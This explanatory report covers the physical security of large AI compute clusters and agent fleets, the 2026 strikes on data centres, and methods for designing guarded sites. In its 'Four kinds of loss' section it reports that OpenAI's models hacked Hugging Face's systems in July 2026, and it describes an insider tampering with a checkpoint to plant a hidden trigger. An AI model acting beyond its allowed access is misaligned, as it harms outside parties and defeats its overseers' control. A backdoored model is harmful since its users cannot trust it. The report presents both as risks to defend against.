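# Physical security of large AI compute clusters and the agent fleets they run

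## What is being protected, and what does concentration change?

Physical security for AI compute clusters means protecting the buildings, machines and stored files behind the most capable AI models from intruders, thieves, saboteurs and armed attack. An AI cluster is many thousands of AI chips in one or more buildings, networked to work as one machine. The chips, called accelerators, are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar parts built for the calculations that train and run AI models. A few companies own or rent the largest clusters, and a single site can now hold equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

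Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart). The buildings need not share a network, so one "data centre" in its rankings can contain a single cluster or several.

### From the grid connection to the management plane

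Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, usually from the public grid, though some operators add their own power plant. Transformers in a substation step the voltage down, and switchgear distributes the power among the buildings. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load briefly while backup generators start. Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat in the chips, and a cooling plant has to remove it continuously, using moving air or liquid pumped past the processors.

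Engineers therefore quote two figures for a site's power. IT power is the electrical capacity the computing hardware needs, and total facility power adds cooling and other overheads. When better evidence is unavailable, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates peak total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other operators.

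The accelerators sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. During a training run, each accelerator does a share of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, so a fault in one chip can delay thousands. Traffic among the chips is far heavier than traffic in and out of the building. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of existing security standards, this pattern undermines the common network defence of dividing a network into segments and inspecting the traffic between them. The networks that join accelerators have no points where that traffic could be inspected.

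Storage systems hold the training data, the code and the models themselves. The management plane consists of the systems that start, stop, configure and update the machines. It includes a small separate computer on each server's circuit board, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart or reconfigure the server remotely even when its main processor is off. Other parts assign jobs to machines and distribute firmware, the low-level software inside each device. An intruder who controls the management plane may be able to reach every machine at once, while one in a chip hall can reach only a few racks. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators give the management plane the highest class of protection on their networks.

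### Weights, checkpoints and agents

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is about the capacity of a laptop's disk.

A training checkpoint is a saved snapshot of an unfinished run. Runs last for weeks or months, and hardware fails often in a machine with so many parts, so the operator saves the state at intervals and restarts from the latest copy after a fault. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment and the other data needed to continue training. It is therefore also a portable copy of the model, and a thief who takes a late one has most of what the operator paid for.

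An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or searching a file, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. An agent fleet is a large number of agents that one operator runs at the same time, usually copies of one or a few models. The agents are software running on accelerators, but they also hold permissions (accounts, passwords, access to code and machines) that let them affect systems far from the building.

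### How large the sites and fleets are

The largest operating site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking is in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Next are Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

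Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the site's capital cost so far at $39.3 billion and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 818,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. The number of physical chips is higher, because Epoch believes the site uses Amazon's Trainium2, which is less powerful than an H100. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch estimates that the buildings open at that time had a capacity of 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has published a current count, but extrapolating from that ratio gives roughly 1.3 million chips today, if the later buildings also use Trainium2.

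Ranking sites by computing capacity gives a different order from ranking them by power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In Epoch AI's data, the largest capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass one million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

Figures for agent fleets come from the laboratories and are harder to check. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The number excludes the company's other platforms and its customers' agents. Such fleets also do some of the work of running the clusters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working on their own, succeeded in 79% of tasks that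 involved monitoring a training run and 35% of tasks that involved launching one. Site operators therefore have to protect these fleets and increasingly rely on them to help run the site.

### Four kinds of loss

Theft has drawn more attention than any other loss. A thief may want the weights or the methods a company used to produce them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that weights are far too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in speech, but people can reveal methods in conversation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The company's security staff found it two days after he allegedly planted it, and the FBI later found a second one in his bag, according to Information Age's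 *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). No court had ruled on the accusations when the company made the case public. If they are true, the target was talk about research and plans in an office a long way from any chip hall, which is a reason not to define "the site" too narrowly.

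Destruction and outage stop the machines from working. The causes range from a failed cooling pump to the military strikes on data centres in 2026.

Covert tampering leaves the machines running but makes their output untrustworthy. Suppose an insider, someone who misuses authorised access, alters a checkpoint while a training run is paused. The run resumes from the altered file, every later checkpoint inherits the change, and the company may release a model that behaves normally except in conditions the insider chose. Tampering can also begin before the hardware arrives. IAPS warns of attackers who modify cables, cooling equipment or power equipment before installation.

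Agents add the possibility that a running system does harm outside the site, either because somebody has seized control of it or because it malfunctions. An attacker who can issue instructions to a fleet can use the model, the hardware and every permission the agents hold, without moving any weights. An example of malfunction occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering this, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

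### Why the losses pull apart

Destroyed machines can be replaced, but at a high cost. Epoch AI estimates that the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle cost $34.5 billion, a little over $2 billion each including chips, and took a year and ten months to go from visible foundations to operation. An owner who lost one building would face roughly that cost per building and a similar delay, or a longer one if chips or transformers were scarce. These losses are very large, but they have an upper limit and an insurer could estimate them.

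Stealing a model's weights leaves the site intact, and the owner can go on using the original. But the owner cannot recall the stolen copy, count how many further copies exist, or install a safeguard or correction on any of them. Some of the damage fades with time, because newer models overtake the stolen one and the thief's commercial advantage shrinks. Time helps much less if the model is dangerous because of a specific ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, since it keeps that ability when better models appear. IAPS values the investment behind a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundredth of the cost of the largest site, so a security plan that ranked assets by replacement cost would wrongly put the weights near the bottom.

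The losses also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Operators notice within minutes if a hall burns out, but a careful thief or saboteur in a cluster would try to stay undetected. According to IAPS, Chinese state hacking groups have stayed inside important American networks for months or years before anyone detected them.

Measures against one loss can make another more likely. Storing extra copies of a checkpoint in distant places protects a run against fire and bombs, but each copy is one more thing to steal. Switching off a cluster stops a theft in progress or a fleet that has gone wrong, but it also causes an outage. If New Carlisle's $39.3 billion is spread evenly over an assumed five-year lifetime, each idle day wastes about $21 million of equipment, before any other cost. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about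 containment and recovery. An operator who has not decided in advance who may order a shutdown will be arguing about it during the incident.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security engineers compare such dangers with three terms. The threat is the attacker: who might act, with what aim and what means. RAND's Security Levels, for instance, sort the attackers of AI systems on a scale from amateurs (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). A vulnerability is a weakness that would let an attempt succeed. The consequence is the harm that follows if it does. For a calculation, analysts turn the first two into probabilities:

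risk = (probability of an attempt) × (probability that the attempt succeeds) × (harm if it succeeds)

As a hypothetical example, if there is a 10% chance in a given year that somebody tries to destroy a $2 billion building, and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $40 million a year. If a better fence and a faster guard force halved the chance of success, they would be worth up to $20 million a year to the owner.

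For a large AI site, this calculation is useful for thinking through the risk but can't give exact answers reliably. Its terms are not independent, since attackers study their targets and prefer the badly defended ones. The probability of an attempt also rises with the value of the target, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects the threat to grow as models become more capable. Nobody has a record of past attacks from which to estimate how often a state will try to steal a frontier model. The size of the harm also depends on whose losses are counted. IAPS argues that private firms will probably spend too little on security because much of the damage from a breach, including damage to national security and to competitors, falls on others. The $20 million in the example is what a better fence is worth to the owner, and it may be worth much more to everyone else.

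The formula separates what a defender can change from what it cannot. An operator has little influence over who wants to attack, but it can make an attack less likely to succeed. It can also limit the consequences of destruction in advance by keeping spare parts, spare capacity and copies of its files elsewhere. Hardly anything reduces the consequences of stolen weights once the copy is out, so nearly all of the effort against theft has to go into prevention.

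### What concentration changes

A single site can hold a small share of the world's AI chips but a large share of the chips one company depends on. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. New Carlisle held about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, a little over 3% of that total. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states. Nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were operating in Indiana that same month, so about half of that million probably stood at one site.

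A site that holds more value justifies better protection. The cost of a perimeter, a guard force and a control room grows more slowly than the number of chips inside, so an operator with one large site can afford measures that would be too expensive across ten small ones. It also has fewer gates to watch and fewer teams to train. But one fire, one strike or one compromised management plane can take away a large part of a company's capacity, and a more valuable target attracts more capable attackers. In terms of the formula, concentration gives the defender a chance to lower vulnerability, but it raises the consequence and probably the threat.

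Whether concentration raises or lowers risk depends on the type of loss. Spreading hardware over several sites limits what a single explosion can destroy, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft, because each site that runs the whole model needs its own copy and a thief needs only one.

Growth quickly makes any assessment outdated. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will rise almost ninefold in 22 months, the time the first buildings at New Carlisle took to go from foundations to operation. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW and a cost of $72.9 billion in early 2028. IAPS observes that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later, so a new site's design should address the threat its owner expects when the site is full, several years after construction begins.

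## What have attacks on data centres shown so far?

Armed attacks on data centres were rare before 2026, so defenders had few cases to learn from. In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia bombarded data centres in Kyiv in September, and Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the Russian company Yandex in October. Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the owners, who want to keep their customers, or from governments at war, and the information on every case is incomplete.

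### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a United Arab Emirates (UAE) data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. Firefighters switched off both the power supply and the backup generators while they put it out, according to an AWS notice that 404 Media quoted. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March AWS had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its UAE sites and that another drone, which came down near a site in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The strikes also set off fire-suppression systems, and the water ruined more equipment, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

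AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Customers who spread work over several zones expect it to keep running if any one zone is lost. The UAE region has three zones. StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* reproduces AWS's later status text, which lists all three as affected. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units that were supposed to fail independently. Separate zones protect well against a burst pipe or a local fire, but these three were all within range of the same drones.

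AWS's repair estimates grew from hours to months. On the first day it expected restoring connections to the burning site to take several hours. On 2 March it expected restoring power in Bahrain to take "at least a day", according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). On 30 April it said the UAE region would need several more months to recover, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* counted 37 services there that AWS still listed as disrupted. Neither region could yet support customers' applications, and AWS had suspended billing in both, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

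Restoring services proved easier than recovering their data. According to Pingoru, customers in the UAE could store and retrieve new files by 3 March, but access to many older files depended on repairs to the damaged buildings. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three zones. Mint reports that the same loss affected two facilities, which may be consistent because a zone can contain more than one building. Most customers had by then moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach, but those who had kept everything in that zone had no copies to restore.

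Iran's intent is fairly clear for the UAE and less so for Bahrain. RUSI, a British defence institute, judged it "highly likely" that Iran chose the UAE data centres deliberately. Iranian strikes elsewhere in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and Iran's drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. In Bahrain the drone landed nearby, and a Georgia Tech article treats intent there as harder to establish. Iran's Fars News Agency nevertheless claimed that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and that its purpose was to learn what role such centres play in supporting enemy forces. AWS declined to comment on that claim, according to Fortune (2026).

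Nobody has shown that the American military was using these sites. The military uses AWS and runs Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence work, as Fortune reported, but The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the damaged centres had military users or whether the strikes hindered any. Legal researchers cited by Georgia Tech say that American rules require government and military data to stay in the United States or on Defense Department bases without special authorisation to move it elsewhere.

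The attacks continued after March. In late July Iran fired missiles at Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, the second attack on the company there, according to UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, which summarises a CNN report. By then, CNN had counted at least five data centres struck by Iran or the United States. Georgia Tech also records a strike on 11 March on a data centre of Iran's Bank Sepah in Tehran.

### The September campaign against Kyiv

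RUSI says the Gulf strikes were the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. That fits the record better than the belief, reported by Fortune, that they were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. A Russian missile had already destroyed a backup government data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to a chronology in RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*.

In September 2026 Russia began striking commercial sites in earnest. On 17 September its Defence Ministry said it had hit the largest data centre running servers for the Ukrainian military. Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026) relayed the claim without independent confirmation. The ministry gave similar reasons for later strikes, but many of the users who lost service were households, banks and television channels.

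For the best-documented sites, the table combines RTVI's chronology, Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), and Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, which draws on an interview with the head of the hosting company MiroHost.

| Site in Kyiv | Date | Reported damage | Effect on users |
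| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeMobile | September; Russia claimed a second strike by 20 September | Extent not public | Temporary faults; most services moved to backup sites |
| MiroHost | 23 September | Destroyed | About 1 customer in 20 affected |
| Parkovyi | 24 September | Extent not public | Faults at a large bank |
| Datagroup | 25 September | Damaged | Services continued from backup sites |
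| Cosmonova | 25 September (RTVI) or 26 September (Meduza) | Room destroyed; permanently closed | Several television channels off the air |

Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that at least eight Ukrainian companies had data centres damaged or destroyed from 23 September onwards. RTVI, citing figures from Ukraine's digital ministry, reported that about 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble with their internet connections.

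MiroHost lost its building but kept about 95% of its customers online because it had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Datagroup said the same of its own backup sites, according to Censor.NET's *Russia continues attacking data centres*. Cosmonova's staff kept its data centre running after a morning strike, but a second strike shut it down permanently. Amazon in Bahrain was also attacked more than once, as was BeMobile, if the Russian ministry's claim is right. An owner who starts repairs in a war zone therefore has to allow for another attack.

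### What Yandex confirmed

Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, a large cloud business and YandexGPT, one of the country's leading AI models. On the night of 7 to 8 October, drones set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, about 300 km from Moscow. Cloud customers noticed faults from about 1:31 a.m., and the company at first acknowledged only an "incident" and power supply problems, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. On its status page, Yandex later attributed the faults to a fire caused by a drone attack and said that the data centre had stopped working completely, Lupa.cz's *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb* reported.

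The second strike hit Kaluga on the morning of 9 October. Yandex said the strike had completely disabled several of the data centre's modules and did not say when they would be restored, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Nobody was injured at either site. Yandex also confirmed that a third strike had shut down the Vladimir data centre entirely. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* dates the third strike to the night of 11 October, though an earlier report from the same Ukrainian outlet gives 10 October.

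The length of the outages is only partly known. In mid-October the researcher Oleg Shakirov said that two of the data centres were still switched off and that nobody really knew how bad the damage was, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026).

The effects on users grew with each site lost. After Sasovo, Yandex said its main consumer services were working, although the Russian Railways website and several other customers' services had failed. After Vladimir, outages also occurred in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. That report also cites a person familiar with Yandex's systems, who told the news site The Bell that the company, which had five large data centres, could absorb the loss of one, but that losing two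 would cause serious problems and damage to three could endanger its core services.

### What T-invariant claims

The strikes matter for AI mainly because of three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its models, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at Vladimir. T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, claims that all three stopped working. It says the cooling system, which blew outside air directly through the server halls, brought in soot that settled in the racks and caused widespread short circuits. UA.News, which summarised T-invariant's investigation, reports that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and that replacing ruined chips could take years because of sanctions.

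Yandex has refused to say whether the attacks affected the supercomputers, and Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* found no independent confirmation that they did. Some of T-invariant's claims are more certain than others. If work at Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, as Yandex said, the machines inside were almost certainly not running, at least for a time. Yandex's statements do not establish whether the machines are damaged. The soot explanation is physically plausible, since cooling air carries smoke and soot can conduct electricity, but nobody has published an inspection of the servers.

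The evidence does not support UA.News' headline claim that the strikes set Russian AI back by years. The two Sasovo supercomputers contained 2,688 Nvidia A100 chips in total, according to the 2021 specifications in Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). By Nvidia's published figures, an A100 does roughly a third as many calculations per second as an H100, so the two machines equal fewer than 1,000 H100s, compared with about 818,000 at New Carlisle. Losing them would still hurt Yandex, which cannot easily buy replacements.

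It is also unclear what the drones were meant to hit at Sasovo. The data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the attackers were targeting the data centre, the plant or both. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strike, but The Free Press Journal reported him as saying that Russia kept hitting Ukraine's data centres and that "we are responding". The strikes on two more Yandex sites within days make it more likely that the campaign as a whole deliberately targeted data centres, though they don't prove that the first night's attack did.

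Ukraine then attacked a Sberbank data centre in the Saratov region with drones on 14 October. According to mitk.am, a senior manager said the attack had not affected operations. Mint describes the site as still under construction, in which case it may have had few operations to disrupt.

### Iran's threat against AI data centres

At the end of November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would strike American economic targets if the United States resumed the war. According to JNS's *Iran threatens to target US data centers if war resumes*, he meant data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East. He named no site in the United States (IBTimes UK, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*).

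Rezaei had issued a similar warning in mid-October, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had earlier threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026). The March strikes are good evidence that Iran can reach data centres there. Rezaei's prediction of an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929 has much less support. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that he offered no evidence for it, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles and drones, and that the American AI industry does not depend only on the Gulf.

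Iran argues that these sites serve the American military and so are not purely civilian. The lawyer Kubo Mačák told mitk.am that, under the Geneva Conventions, a data centre becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. He added that powering military AI tools could be grounds for treating it as one. Most of a cloud site's many tenants cannot find out whether another tenant's work has made their building a target.

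### Violence inside the United States

In the American cases of 2026, individuals attacked people's homes. In April, somebody fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a local data centre. The same month, somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, saw no coordinated campaign behind the violence.

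Opposition to data centres is widespread, and nearly all of it is peaceful. In the November midterm elections, voters favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by IBTimes UK. When Rezaei's interview circulated online, some users joked that Iran should strike the data centre in their own town. IBTimes UK found no reported link between those posts and Iran or any attack. Still, the two attacks in April show that a security plan that covers only a data centre's perimeter leaves out the officials and executives whose addresses are easier to find.

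### Two fires without an attacker

Accidents have done damage on a similar scale. On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one of four data centre buildings that the French company OVHcloud ran in Strasbourg and damaged part of a second. The company had to switch off the two undamaged buildings and took weeks to restore the site. About 3.6 million websites went offline. The building that burned had no automatic extinguishing system and no single switch to cut off its electricity, which delayed the firefighters. Some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were at the same site.

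On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon during work to move the batteries. More than 700 government systems went down, and officials needed nearly two months to restore almost all of them. The fire also destroyed a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The government had kept no outside copy because there was too much data to back up.

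Both fires started in backup power equipment. An attacker would have had to get past guards or air defences to cause the same damage. Outside a war zone, an owner may well be more likely to lose a building to an ordinary electrical fire than to an attack, and the measures that limit such fires also help against some of the secondary damage from a drone strike.

The drive that burned in Daejeon had no backup, but an AI company can afford to keep a copy of its latest checkpoint elsewhere. That drive could have held more than 800 copies of a model with a trillion weights. The difficulty for an AI company is keeping the extra copy secret.

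### How far the record applies to AI clusters

Nearly all the targets were general cloud, hosting or telecommunications sites. Yandex's supercomputers are the only known AI training machines at the sites hit, and they are tiny by current standards. There is no public report of a physical attack on a leading American training cluster.

The mild outcomes in Kyiv probably understate how long a large AI site would be out of action after an attack. MiroHost could move its customers abroad because a website needs little computing power and runs almost anywhere. A frontier training run needs many thousands of accelerators on one fast network, and few companies keep a second cluster of that size idle. If a copy of the checkpoint were stored elsewhere, the work done so far would survive, but the run would have to wait for another cluster or for repairs. The first buildings at New Carlisle took 22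 months to build.

The cases also can't be used to reliably estimate how likely an attack is. They come from two wars, and within each war one strike helped provoke the next, so they are not independent. Drones that missed or were shot down mostly go unreported, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. No military attacked a data centre in Indiana or Texas, far from any front line, in 2026, but that is little guide to the risk in a war where an enemy could reach that far.

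The recorded attacks include no thefts. The strikes on Amazon, the Kyiv operators and Yandex all came from the air, and nobody is reported to have entered a building. They tested roofs, power supplies and backups, but not the fences, locks and guards that have taken up most data centre security spending.

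## How is a guarded site designed and tested?

The standard method for planning fences, locks and guard forces comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government weapons laboratory, which developed it to keep intruders away from reactors and nuclear material. The usual account of it is *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001), a textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia, a member of Sandia's technical staff. The method produces a physical protection system, meaning the sensors, barriers and guards that together detect, delay and stop an intruder. Little in the method is specific to nuclear sites, so the designer of an AI campus can use it too, as long as the attacker has to come in person.

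### Starting with the attacker

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), which Sandia produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses civilian reactors, sets out the order of work. Designers first define the attacker and the outcome they have to prevent, then study the site and identify the targets. They choose equipment only after that, and they keep revising the design until their analysis shows that it would defeat the attacker they defined. Without the earlier steps, an owner has no standard for judging equipment such as cameras.

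The attackers may be outsiders, insiders, or outsiders with inside help, and may use force, stealth or deceit, such as a false badge. The definition also covers what they know about the site, how motivated they are, and which tools and weapons they carry.

Designers can't protect everything, so they look for the smallest set of things they must keep safe to prevent the bad outcome. At a reactor, analysts identify "target sets", combinations of equipment whose joint loss would probably damage the core. The same idea works for cooling at an AI site. If either of two pumps can cool a hall, a saboteur has to destroy both to cause an outage, so guards can prevent it by reliably protecting one. The idea works less well for theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model weights, so guards have to protect every copy.

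### Detection, delay and response

A sensor that trips has not yet detected anyone. Whitehead and colleagues count a detection only when a person has looked at the alarm and judged it to be real. Animals, wind and passing staff set off many sensors, and guards who have walked to the fence forty times for a fox will be slower the next time. One remedy is to raise an alarm only if two different kinds of sensor trip within a short window. If the nuisance alarms are unrelated and fairly rare, their combined rate is

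combined rate = (window in minutes ÷ 60) × (first sensor's rate) × (second sensor's rate)

with all rates in alarms per hour. Two sensors that each give two nuisance alarms an hour would produce only one every 30 hours with a half-minute window. The drawback is that a real intruder must also trip both. If each sensor notices an intruder 90% of the time, independently of the other, the pair does so only 81% of the time.

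Delay comes from walls, doors, locks and anything else that takes time to get through. Response has two parts, interruption and neutralisation. Interruption means that enough guards reach the right place before the intruder has finished. Neutralisation means that the guards then defeat the intruder, who surrenders, flees, or is captured or killed.

The timing of these functions has to be planned together. Delay helps the guards only after the intruder is detected, because nobody calls them before then, so a fence that nobody is watching gives them no extra time. Detection must also come early enough for the guards to arrive before the intruder finishes. A sensor therefore counts only if the delay remaining after it exceeds the guards' response time, and the last point on the path where this is true is the critical detection point. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL)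 show how to find it. The analyst starts at the end of the intruder's path and adds up the delays backwards until the total exceeds the response time, which is 100 seconds in the slides' example.

### A worked example

Suppose an intruder has to pass three barriers to wreck equipment in a server hall. Each barrier has a sensor that trips as the intruder starts to breach it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

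| Step | Chance of detection | Time the step takes | Time left when the step begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence and yard | 0.5 | 90 s | 420 s |
| Building door | 0.8 | 180 s | 330 s |
| Hall door | 0.9 | 90 s | 150 s |
| Wrecking the equipment | none | 60 s | 60 s |

The guards need 300 seconds to confirm an alarm, equip themselves and reach the hall. An alarm at the building door leaves them 330 seconds, which is just enough. The hall door has the best sensor on the site, but an alarm there leaves only 150 seconds, so the sensor doesn't help the guards arrive in time. The building door is therefore the critical detection point.

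If the two useful sensors work independently, the intruder gets past both with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9

If the guards would win 70% of the confrontations that follow, then

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

A slower response makes the result worse in jumps, because each jump removes a sensor from the calculation.

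| Response time | Sensors that count | P(interruption) | P(effective) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | All three | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 5 minutes | Fence, building door | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 6 minutes | Fence | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 8 minutes | None | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the response time from five minutes to six nearly halves the protection. The owner could recover the loss without faster guards by adding a little more than 30 seconds of delay anywhere between the building door and the equipment, but the same delay outside the fence would not help. Cutting the response time from five minutes to two adds only six percentage points of protection, because neutralisation is then the weak term. Better-trained or more numerous guards would help more.

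P(effective) can also be used in the risk formula from the start of this report, since the probability that an attempt succeeds is 1 − P(effective). For a hypothetical $2 billion building with a 10% yearly chance of an attempt, the expected loss is $74 million a year at an effectiveness of 0.63 and $130 million at 0.35, so the extra minute costs $56 million a year.

### How far to trust the number

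Most sites offer an intruder hundreds of paths, and a site is only as effective as its weakest path. If the site in the example also had a loading dock where the only useful sensor detected 60% of intruders, the site's effectiveness would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a better fence sensor would not change that. Designers therefore try to balance protection across paths. Whitehead and colleagues note that a two-foot concrete wall is wasted if its door is flimsy, as is a vault door in a wall that hand tools could open in seconds.

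Independence is a strong assumption. Two sensors on the same power supply, or two cameras in the same fog, can fail together. If the fence sensor in the example always missed the intruders that the door sensor missed, the chance of interruption would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

Real response times also vary. Suppose the guards take between 240 and 390 seconds, with all values equally likely. The average is 315 seconds, which is less than the 330 available at the building door, but the guards would arrive too late for 40% of alarms there. The chance of interruption drops to 0.74 and effectiveness to 0.52. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) accounts for variation by simulating many attacks with randomly drawn values, which lets the critical detection point move from one run to the next.

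The neutralisation term is the hardest to justify. Whitehead and colleagues say that no acceptable standard method exists for calculating it, and experts who estimate it can disagree with no way to settle who is right. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), the material for an international training course, defines effectiveness as the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation. Yet the same slides describe multiplying an interruption figure from a path model by a neutralisation figure from a crude computer model as a "now-discredited" shortcut. The outcome of a fight depends on details that a path model leaves out, such as where each guard is standing and who arrives first. In practice, analysts write a detailed scenario for a weak path and then play it out on a map, in a computer simulation or with people. The formula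 is still useful for comparing early designs, when there are no guards yet to test, but its results are too imprecise to quote to an insurer to two decimal places.

### Writing the design basis threat

Every figure above is based on a particular attacker. A more skilled one would get through the doors faster and trip fewer sensors. A site's design basis threat is the written description of the attacker the site must be able to defeat.

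The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, published *National nuclear security threat assessment, design basis threats and representative threat statements* (2021), which recommends starting with a national assessment. A government collects information from national, regional and global sources to work out which adversaries are credible and what they can do. Officials then turn the assessment into a threat statement for a type of site, taking into account its location and design, what the operator and the state can afford, and how much caution is needed to keep public confidence. The statement will probably leave out some threats from the assessment.

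A regulator can use the result in two ways. For the most dangerous sites, it can give the operator the design basis threat and require proof that the site would defeat it, leaving the operator to choose the defences. For less dangerous sites, it can work out the necessary measures itself and prescribe them. Prescribed measures are easier to inspect, but they give the operator no reason to ask whether they would work together.

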